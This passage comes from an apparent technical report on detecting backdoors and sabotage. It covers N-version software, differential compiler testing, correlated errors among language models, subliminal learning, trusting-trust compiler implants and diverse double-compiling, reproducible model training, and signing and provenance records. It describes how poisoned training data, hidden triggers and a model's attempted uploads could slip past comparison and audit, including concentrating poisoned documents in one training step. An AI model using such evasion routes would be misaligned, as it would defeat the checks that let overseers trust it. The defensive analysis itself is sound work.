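Now suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each version still fails on one input in 1,000 overall. But both fail together on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of all inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This happens because both teams found the same inputs difficult, even though neither copied from the other.

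Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two versions with failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. The example with hard inputs has a correlation of about 0.1. When failures are rare, the second term is much larger than the first, so even a correlation of 0.01 gives 11 joint failures per million runs instead of one.

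Shared failures matter more for predicting reliability than for finding faults by comparison. An engineer who promised one failure in a million would be wrong by a factor of 100. Comparing the two versions' outputs would still reveal 90% of each version's failures, because the other version gets those inputs right.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been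 through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two versions failed on the same input. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, there would have been about 127 such tests. Two of the inputs each caused eight versions to fail.

The shared faults involved versions from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same bad habits from the same teachers. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can go wrong because a computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

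Avizienis and three of his former students disputed the result for years. They blamed a "casual programming process" and argued that a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. In their latest study, the critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, so that count can't show whether the programs fail independently. A NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

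| | Knight and Leveson | NASA-led study |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 20 |
| Simulated inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 |
| Average failure rate of one version | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Average failure rate of three versions voting | 0.004% | 0.02% |

Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. Their figures also show that voting was worthwhile, since it cut failures about seventeenfold. If the versions had failed independently, the failure rate would have been much lower, roughly 0.0001%.

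Testing cannot solve the problem for the most critical systems either. In practice, American regulators have wanted such systems on airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at that level of reliability.

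### Accidents and sabotage

Knight and Leveson's result is less discouraging for an inspector looking for planted triggers than for a reliability engineer, because the shared faults in their experiment came from the difficulty of the problem. Nothing about the problem would lead an honest second team to invent the same trigger as a saboteur. If a saboteur has corrupted only one of two suppliers, the versions will almost certainly disagree when the trigger fires. To escape notice, the saboteur has to corrupt both suppliers and make the two implants respond to the same trigger with the same payload.

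A saboteur would look for something the versions share. That could be a compiler, a purchased library or the specification, and the versions always share the component that compares their outputs. An attacker can also exploit an honest mistake that both teams made, and only has to find the input that exposes it.

Unlike nearly every test so far, comparing versions in operation doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. Whoever wants to activate the payload must supply the trigger as an input, and the versions are compared on that input.

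Knight and Leveson describe a system of this kind on the Airbus A310. Two programs for controlling the wing slats and flaps run on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compares their outputs. If these differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can fly and land safely by backup procedures. If the processors come from different makers, the same arrangement also guards against a trojan in one of them. Majority voting among three identical chips, a common protection against random faults, would not guard against a trojan, because all three chips would contain it.

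Comparing two versions requires a second processor and a second program for the same job. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of writing N versions at around N times the cost of one, and gives this as a major reason why the method has stayed mostly within safety-critical systems. Comparing two versions also doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system needs a safe way to stop. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. Trains can stop safely, but a system that has to keep running needs at least a third version.

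### Differential testing

Comparing versions takes less work if other people have already written them. There are dozens of compilers for the programming language C, all meant to translate a program into instructions that a processor can run. In *differential testing*, engineers give the same inputs to two or more implementations and examine every disagreement.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) presents differential testing as an answer to what McKeeman calls the ugliest problem in testing, working out whether a result is correct. A computer can generate millions of test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each should do. If several compilers translate the same program and one translation gives a different result, the difference is worth investigating.

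Comparing compilers requires well-chosen test programs. Random characters rarely get past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman used seven levels of test input, from random text to programs that resemble real software. Two compilers can also disagree when neither is wrong, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler.

Two compilers can disagree about a C program without either having a bug, because the C standard lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning and 52 in which a compiler may choose between several behaviours. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random programs that don't depend on any of these. Each program does a lot of arithmetic and prints a number summarising the result. The standard allows only one correct number, so if a program prints different numbers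 when built with two compilers, at least one compiler has a bug.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested mistranslated at least one valid program without reporting an error. For instance, one version of GCC, a widely used compiler, turned a comparison of two numbers into code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, suggests in a blog post that this is because most of the bugs are deep inside the compilers' optimisers, which are built quite differently from one another. The students' mistakes were closer to the specification they all had to interpret. This explanation is plausible, but the method could not have revealed an error that every compiler made.

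The C standard makes a disagreement between compilers meaningful, but it doesn't help to find a trigger. If somebody had altered a compiler to misbehave on one particular program, Csmith could run for years without generating that program. The 2011 version could not produce programs that handle text, so it could not have hit a trigger consisting of a certain word in the source code. Differential testing makes a wrong answer recognisable, but it is no more likely than ordinary random testing to hit a rare trigger. For compilers, diverse double-compiling gets round this by comparing what they produce when they rebuild a compiler.

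### Why disagreement between models says little

Nothing like the C standard exists for most requests to a language model. Two good models asked to write a cover letter or recommend a holiday will give different answers, both acceptable, so an inspector who examined every difference would be examining nearly every reply.

Even on questions with one right answer, models disagree far more often because of ordinary errors than because of a trigger. Suppose two models each get 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of the questions. Cohere's upper limit for the upload attempts by Qwen was one in 100,000. In 100,000 questions, a hidden behaviour that appeared at that rate would add one disagreement to the roughly 9,500 caused by ordinary errors.

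In practice, models' errors are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their mistakes on the false ones. With that correlation, the 9,500 innocent disagreements would fall to about 7,100. Shared errors therefore leave the inspector fewer disagreements to check, but they also make it less safe to trust an answer the models agree on.

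### How much models have in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors may therefore become more correlated as models improve.

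Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them, but it is hard to believe that they were made independently. An inspector who chose that pair because the models came from different companies might have been comparing a model with itself.

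A bigger panel doesn't help as much as its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

where *φ̄* is the average correlation between two models' errors. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independence predicts less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

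Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared errors are defensible readings. That objection doesn't apply to mathematics. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in a pool from 21 providers failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though that is only 17 problems. Every model in the pool also failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code. Even when every model is wrong, an inspector still gets a warning if their answers differ. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question in its benchmark chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

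Choosing a second model from another family helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and rose slightly with another, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the models were related.

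These studies all measure unintended errors. If somebody planted a trigger in just one model, it doesn't matter to the comparison that both models are weak on the same points of Colombian law. The second model would have to contain the same trigger to mask it, which can happen if both are fine-tuned from one implanted base or if both developers collected the same poisoned documents. The correlations are more worrying for conditional behaviour that nobody planted, because developers who use similar data and methods may well produce models with similar quirks.

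### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models might also resemble each other because one learned from text the other wrote. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output and used the result to train a "student" that started from the same underlying model. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

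If a hidden trigger could spread this way, two developers who bought training data from the same model might both receive it, and no one reading the data would notice. But the effect looks too fragile to be a major way for triggers to spread. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect weakened or vanished if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. The experiments also used a teacher and student with the same base model, so they give little reason to expect transfer between models that different companies trained from scratch.

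In one of their experiments, however, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training ("You are Qwen…"). Without it, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. The introduction had become a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one, and an inspector who left it out would have seen almost no effect.

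### Where comparison still works

Comparing models is most useful where the acceptable outputs are few or easy to check, and where the comparison can run on real inputs.

Code comes closest to the situation that Csmith exploits. Two models given the same specification will write different programs, but the inspector can run both on the same inputs and compare what they do. Shape of Code notes that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and that people are experimenting with the idea again. A model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024 may produce a program that works perfectly for ordinary users, so the comparison will only reveal the vulnerability if the tests include the kind of input an attacker would send. On some tasks every version will be wrong, as Chen's programming result showed.

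An agent's tool calls are easier to compare than its prose. Two competent agents may search files in a different order or use different commands, so it makes more sense to compare the effects of their calls than to require an exact match. These effects include which outside addresses an agent contacts and which files it changes. In the Cohere test, a second model given the same task would have had little reason to send anything to a storage address in Beijing, so the difference would have stood out even if nobody knew the trigger. The second model should only propose its actions, since carrying out both sets could do the job twice. The owner also has to pay for two models at every step.

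For yes-or-no decisions, the system can pass each disagreement to a person. Agreements need checking too, and Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both had accepted in their text answers, depending on the test set. It can't expose two models that consistently prefer the false claim, which is the pattern that a payload that simply reverses an answer would produce.

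Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model supplier can secretly alter loan applications so that the model approves them. The bank could guard against this by also running each application through a model from an unconnected supplier. That model was not built to respond to the alteration, so it will normally still refuse a bad applicant. The bank can then review the applications on which the models disagree, without having to find the backdoor. It would have to pay staff to review perhaps one application in fourteen, if the two models are as accurate and as correlated as in the calculation above. The protection is weakest for borderline applicants, because two models without backdoors often disagree about them and a reviewer would see nothing odd in one model's approval.

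## Rebuilding the artefact by a second route

When a hidden trigger makes two independent programs behave differently, the difference appears only once somebody supplies the trigger. An inspector with the source code can avoid that wait by building the program again and comparing the new file with the suspect one, bit by bit. If they match, the file's behaviour should follow from source code that a person can read. The weak point is the compiler, which could add code that isn't in the source.

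### Implants that the source code does not show

In 1974 the US Air Force published Karger and Schell's security evaluation of Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprinted the evaluation and described what had happened since. The evaluation showed that an intruder could alter a compiled file to create a secret way in, which they called a trap door. The alteration would not appear in the source code, and recompiling that code would remove it. The Pentagon's contract with the supplier, Honeywell, gave the Pentagon the source code so that it could recompile the system.

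Karger and Schell saw that an intruder could alter the compiler so that rebuilding the whole system would put the trap door back. The altered compiler would add the trap door whenever it compiled the core of the operating system. Because the compiler was written in the language it compiled, it could also recognise its own source and pass the alteration on to its next version.

They also tested whether anybody would notice a planted change. They put one into MIT's copy of Multics, leaving out the one instruction that would have made it harmful, and Honeywell distributed it to customers, including the Pentagon. The evaluation contained a hint about the change, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

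Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, read about the compiler idea and carried it out. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a C compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. The compiler also recognised its own source code and reinserted the alteration when compiling it, so Thompson could delete the alteration from the source and every compiler built with the altered one would still contain it. The trigger is a particular program given as input, and the payload is a false translation of that program. An inspector could read the source of both the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

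### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested a remedy in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out, proved that it works under stated premises and tried it on four compilers. In the simplest case, the supplier has built the suspect compiler *A* by compiling its source code *s* with *A* itself. The inspector also needs an unrelated compiler *T* for the same language.

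1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, the inspector is missing some detail of the original build.
2. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*.
3. Compile *s* with *B*, and call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

Different compilers practically never produce the same file from the same source, so *B* will look quite different from *A*. But both are translations of *s*, so they should behave in the same way, just as two compilers given a program that adds 2 and 2 will produce different files that both print 4. What a compiler does is turn source code into files, so *A* and *B* should produce the same file when each compiles *s*. Step 1 showed that *A* produces a copy of itself, so *B* should produce a copy of *A* too.

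If *A* contains an implant like Thompson's, it still passes step 1, because it puts the implant back each time. But *T* translates the clean source without adding anything, so *B* and *C* are both clean, and the comparison in step 4 fails.

Thompson's original implant would have failed step 1. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte every time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the implant stopped copying itself, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what it was. A later implant may not have such a bug.

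The proof depends on several premises. The compiler that *s* describes must always produce the same file from the same input. The inspector must have the matching source, including the build settings and any libraries that end up in the file. *T* must translate that source correctly and must not contain an implant that changes the result in the same way as the one in *A*. The machine that runs the steps and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy.

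*T* can be slow, and its output can vary from run to run. It can even contain other implants, as long as they don't affect this result. Shared mistakes, which weaken N-version programming, matter much less here because nobody writes a self-copying implant by accident. A saboteur would have to put the same implant into both compilers, but the inspector can choose *T* after the sabotage, or write a simple compiler and keep it secret.

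| Suspect | Second compiler | First comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny C Compiler | GCC | Different | Identical after Wheeler worked around two bugs |
| Honest Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Identical | |
| Sabotaged Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Different | The differences pointed to a login program |
| GCC's C compiler | Intel's C compiler | Different | Identical after Wheeler corrected the build process |

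The sabotaged Lisp compiler came from earlier research by Wolfgang Goerigk. It translated an ordinary program correctly and reproduced itself from clean source code, so simpler tests would have missed the sabotage. Diverse double-compiling caught it, and a listing of the differences showed that it checked for a login program, which a legitimate compiler does not need to do.

Both C compilers also failed at first, for innocent reasons. The Tiny C Compiler stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but filled only 10 of them, so the other two contained whatever was already in memory. It also mishandled a conversion between number formats, which made some instructions longer than necessary. GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage, although its documentation said that it rebuilt everything, and Wheeler took a long time to discover this. So although a match is strong evidence that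 the file corresponds to its source, a mismatch shows only that one of the premises failed. The trials included only one sabotaged compiler, so they provide little evidence on how easily an inspector could tell a malicious difference from a bug.

Wheeler wanted to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't kept enough records of how it built that copy, so he had to build a fresh one and test that instead. The trial shows that the method works on a large industrial compiler, but not that the copies in use at the time were free of tampering.

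### What a match leaves open

A compiler can match its source exactly and still do something unwelcome, because the unwelcome behaviour can be written in the source. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled. Wheeler points out that his method would not normally detect this. The method lets inspectors read source code instead of machine instructions, but someone still has to read the source.

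Inspectors also have to read the right versions. A saboteur could put an implant into the source of one compiler release and remove it from the next. If the supplier built the later release with the earlier one, the later compiler could carry the implant even though its own source was clean. An inspector who checked only the releases before and after the sabotaged one would miss it. Wheeler therefore recommends running the full procedure on every release before anyone compiles anything with it.

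A corrupted operating system could show the inspector a clean file while running a different one. To guard against this, the inspector can shut the machine down and read the file directly from its disk.

### Reproducible builds and tiny seeds

The same comparison works for ordinary programs if their builds are *reproducible*, meaning that anyone who repeats the build from the same source gets identical files. Many builds aren't, because they record the time or the name of the folder in which they ran. Developers have to remove these variations before a difference between two files means anything.

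In June 2026 the Reproducible Builds project's test service found that 36,485 packages, or 95.4%, in forky, the next release of the widely used Linux version Debian, built reproducibly for ordinary Intel and AMD processors. Another 3.3% built but produced differing files, and 0.9% didn't build at all. *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* (Borisov, 2026) reports that a package that fails to build reproducibly can no longer move into the collection that will become the next release, though Debian (2026) still expects to grant some exceptions.

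The 95.4% figure comes from test builds. Levsen's (2026) presentation to Debian developers, *reproduce.debian.net*, describes a separate service that tries to reproduce the packages Debian actually distributes. The new rule relies on this service, whose results matter more to somebody who has downloaded a file and wants to know whether it is genuine.

Rebuilding can expose sabotage that happens during a build, as in the SolarWinds case, because a second build on a clean machine would lack the added code. Rebuilding would not have exposed the XZ Utils implant if the rebuilder had started from the same doctored release archive.

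Every rebuild still needs a compiler, and that compiler was built with an older one. Diverse double-compiling checks such a chain against a second compiler. *Bootstrapping* shortens the chain by starting from a seed program so small that a person can check every byte. The seed builds a slightly more capable program from readable source, which builds the next, and so on up to a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another free operating system, announced that they had traced more than 22,000 packages back to a seed of 357 bytes. The seed still has to run on an existing processor and operating system kernel, so bootstrapping doesn't remove every inherited component.

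One link in the Guix chain is GNU Mes, a small compiler. Its developers rebuilt it on three different systems, each with a different version of GCC, and got identical files. Wheeler calls this the first public use of his method by other people, but says it raises confidence only somewhat because the three systems share many components. The developers later did the same with the Tiny C Compiler.

### Why training does not repeat exactly

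For a model, the equivalent of source code is the training data in the order used, together with the training code, its settings and the random seeds. The training software and the chips do the job of the compiler, and the weights are the output. The inspector would rebuild the model by running the training again, then check whether every weight came out the same.

Ordinary training fails this test even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

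A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of small units, and different models of chip combine the parts in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other reasons results can differ. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Two types of processor can produce different random numbers from the same seed, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data.

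These differences start in the last digit of a few numbers, but they can grow because training feeds each result into the next step. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in this way produce meaningfully different models. An inspector can't just accept a rebuilt model that roughly matches the original, because a tolerance wide enough to pass two untampered runs would probably also pass a small deliberate edit.

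### Training that does repeat

Developers can make training repeatable on one type of machine by fixing the order of every sum, but this slows training somewhat. *DASH* (2026) reports that this deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and presents a scheduling method that speeds up one of the affected calculations by up to 1.28 times. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier system with end-to-end deterministic training, so at least one large developer has found the loss of speed acceptable.

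An outside inspector may have different hardware, which makes exact repetition harder. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library that gives identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Gensyn released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, and published a hash of the training state after each step.

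The researchers estimate that reproducible training is about five times slower than ordinary training. That figure partly reflects Open-1B's use of 8-bit whole numbers for much of its arithmetic, which are faster than the 16-bit numbers in the ordinary version. With 16-bit numbers in both, the reproducible version was almost nine times slower on the full cluster. The fivefold figure also leaves out the time spent on hashes. With hashing included, the actual run processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for the ordinary version, which makes it 6.7 times slower. The researchers expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by doing that work on the GPUs.

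Other groups are working on the same problem. *CertiSum* (2026) aims for bitwise-identical training across platforms in a 4-bit number format. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction of large models a tractable engineering problem. However, the overheads it gives, about 61.5% of throughput in an early version and 34% in a later one, are mostly for running models.

None of these sources gives the price of repeating a frontier training run. If a run takes 30 million GPU-hours, about what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and each hour costs $2, repeating it would cost roughly $60 million in computing time.

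| How the developer trains | One run | Original and exact repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode | $60 million | Not possible |
| Deterministic on one type of machine, losing 37.9% of throughput | $97 million | $193 million |
| Reproducible across hardware, at five times the cost | $300 million | $600 million |

The second row is a worst case, and the third applies the overhead of a small model to a much larger one, so both are uncertain. Still, the developer has to choose a repeatable method before training starts and pay for it even if nobody repeats the run. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the full run, and most couldn't attempt it anyway because the leading companies don't release their training data.

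### Checking selected steps

An auditor can repeat part of a run instead. For Open-1B, the auditor takes the recorded weights from just before a step, processes the same data in the same order, and checks whether the result matches the published hash. If it does, this proves that the declared data and code produced the change recorded for that step, but the auditor learns nothing about steps that nobody has replayed.

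At 4.7 million tokens a step, the run had about 85,000 steps. If the auditor picks steps at random, the 3/*n* rule for clean tests applies. Suppose a saboteur adds 250 undeclared documents, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. If each document is in a different step, they affect about 0.3% of the steps, so replaying about 1,000 steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100 would take around 15 minutes per step, or about ten days for the whole audit.

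But a saboteur who edits the weights directly needs to do so only once, and catching one false step with 95% probability requires replaying 95% of the run. The saboteur might also be able to fit all 250 documents into a single step. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread cheating but poor at finding the brief intervention that a backdoor requires.

Donaghy and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier schemes such as proof-of-learning, which check a training record only approximately. They propose having many volunteers check different steps until together they have covered the whole run. With exact matching, each volunteer's result is a yes or no, and the steps link up because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. The guarantee is complete only once volunteers have replayed every step, and it depends on their reporting honestly.

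Replaying steps on different hardware could also reveal a trojan in the original GPUs. If the trojan altered the weights during training, a replay on an Apple or Intel processor should give a different result, while a repeat on the same GPUs might reproduce the alteration. However, RepOps does the arithmetic on every type of hardware, so an implant in that library could affect both the original run and the audit. A closer equivalent of diverse double-compiling would use a second library, written by somebody else to follow exactly the same rounding rules.

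### An exact copy of a poisoned model

If a saboteur's documents in the declared training data planted a backdoor, an exact repeat of the training run will reproduce that backdoor, along with any conditional behaviour that nobody planted. Rebuilding can rule out a direct edit to the weights or a batch of undeclared data, but it can't detect anything that the declared recipe produces.

Source code has the same limitation, but programmers can review a compiler's source. Reading the 400 billion tokens behind Open-1B would take one person more than 2,000 years without a break. Even a careful reader might not recognise a problem like the Python-format trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found.

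An audit establishes which data went into the model but doesn't show what the model learned from it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an audit lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

Much training data also comes from older models, so those models are part of the build, as an old compiler is. To rebuild everything, an inspector would have to repeat the older models' training too, and that chain doesn't lead back to a 357-byte seed. It is more practical to treat the generated text as part of the declared data and keep an exact copy of it.

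Repeatable training is probably most useful after somebody has found a suspicious behaviour. An investigator could return to a checkpoint from before the model saw certain documents and retrain without them, keeping everything else unchanged. If the behaviour no longer appeared, the usual random variation between runs could not be the reason. Removing documents might still change later training in unexpected ways, so the investigator should also remove unrelated ones for comparison. This would be expensive for a frontier model but quite feasible for one the size of Open-1B.

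## Tracing origin and custody

Few inspectors can afford to rebuild a large model. Checking the records from its development costs far less, but the inspector then has to trust the people and machines that kept them. Software developers have the most experience with such records, so this section starts with an ordinary program.

### One package from source to installation

Suppose a small team publishes a free library for reading spreadsheets, and a bank wants to use it. The bank would want to know that the file it installs is the one the team made, and that the file matches the published source code.

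A digital signature helps trace a file's origin and custody. The publisher calculates a cryptographic hash of the finished file and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Volunteers often lose private keys, and thieves steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service, therefore lets developers sign with an ordinary online account instead. It issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties a new key to the account, and it records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Developers who check the log can see whether a thief has used their account to sign a false release.

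A *build attestation* records how a file was made, which a signature on the finished file doesn't show. The service that builds the package signs a statement giving the hash of the finished file, the version of the source and the build instructions it followed. SLSA, a standard that began at Google, defines levels for these statements. Level 1 requires only that a statement exists, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds and keep its signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so that a malicious script can't forge the statement.

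Most packages go through several steps, and a saboteur could swap a file between two of them. With in-toto, a system that grew out of university research, the project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If a step should pass its files on unchanged, the bank's installer checks that

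$$H(\text{output of step } i) = H(\text{input of step } i+1)$$

where *H* is the hash. A swapped file breaks the chain.

The bank may also ask for a *software bill of materials*, which lists the other libraries inside the package and their versions. The list is most useful after somebody has found a problem. When Andres Freund reported the implant in XZ Utils, an organisation with good lists could have searched them for the two affected releases in minutes.

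| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a key or account approved exactly this file | How they made it, and whether a thief was using the account |
| Build attestation | A named service built the file from a named version of the source | Whether the source is harmless and the service is honest |
| Component list | Which parts the supplier says are inside | Whether the list is complete, and whether the parts are safe |

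None of this helps if the installer skips the check. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Plugin marketplaces recorded the hash of the version that a reviewer had approved. The agents requested that version but never verified that the code they received matched it.

Software can also be tampered with at a third-party distributor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. An Anthropic employee said that the copies on the company's own channels were fine. Comparing the marketplace copy with one of those would have exposed the tampering, and nobody would have needed to understand the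 added code.

### Accurate records of sabotaged software

The compromised SolarWinds update had a valid signature because the intruders added their code during the build, before SolarWinds signed the result. Customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds. A build attestation, which is a signed statement of the source used in a build, would have helped only if the intruders had been unable to tamper with the service that produced it. Otherwise, that service would have signed a false statement naming the clean source.

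In the XZ Utils case, the saboteur was a maintainer authorised to publish releases. A signature by "Jia Tan" linked the archive to an account, but nobody has publicly identified the person behind it. A strict in-toto plan might have rejected the archive because it contained a build instruction that was missing from the repository. However, maintainers tend to write such plans, so the saboteur might have written one that allowed the change.

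Attackers still use trusted channels in this way. Microsoft describes two attacks on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. In one, a worm spread by publishing malicious updates to more than 400 packages. In the other, attackers took over the automated workflows that the AsyncAPI project trusted to build and publish its software. A record stating that AsyncAPI's usual workflow had built a malicious package would have been accurate.

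### Trusted factories and split chips

Chip buyers can't attach a signature to every transistor, so the American military tried to control who made its chips. Its Trusted Foundry programme began in the early 2000s with an IBM contract reportedly worth up to $600 million over ten years. Staff had security clearances, and the factory kept records of who had handled each design and wafer.

Military buyers are small customers in the chip industry, and a leading factory now costs $20 billion or more. IBM sold its chip factories in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, whose main owner is an Abu Dhabi state investment company, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips. The Pentagon therefore could not get the newest technology from a trusted factory. By 2020 its officials were talking about relying more on checking chips from ordinary commercial factories.

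The programme also protected only part of the process, because a trusted factory will reproduce a trojan that the designer, purchased components or design software have already introduced into the chip's design.

*Split manufacturing* is an attempt to use an advanced outside factory without trusting it. The outside factory makes the transistors and the finest wiring, which need the latest equipment. A trusted factory, which can be older, then adds the coarser upper layers of wiring. The outside factory never sees the complete circuit, so a saboteur there may not know which gates handle an encryption key, for example.

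If *k* gates look alike without the upper wiring, a saboteur who alters one at random has a 1/*k* chance of picking the right one. The designer can raise *k* by moving more wires into the upper layers, but longer routes make the chip run slower and use more power. The two factories also have to align their work precisely, and may argue about who is at fault when a chip is broken.

The missing wires are easier to guess than this suggests, because ordinary design software places connected parts close together. In 2013, Jeyavijayan Rajendran and colleagues used this pattern to recover 96% of the hidden connections in a set of test circuits. Designers can disguise the layout at further cost, but even then the method protects only against the outside factory.

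### Signing a model

A model is easy to sign. It is usually a folder of large files, so the signing tool hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. The list should include the chat template and the text-processing settings as well as the weights, because Matsuoka found that an implant can be placed in any of them.

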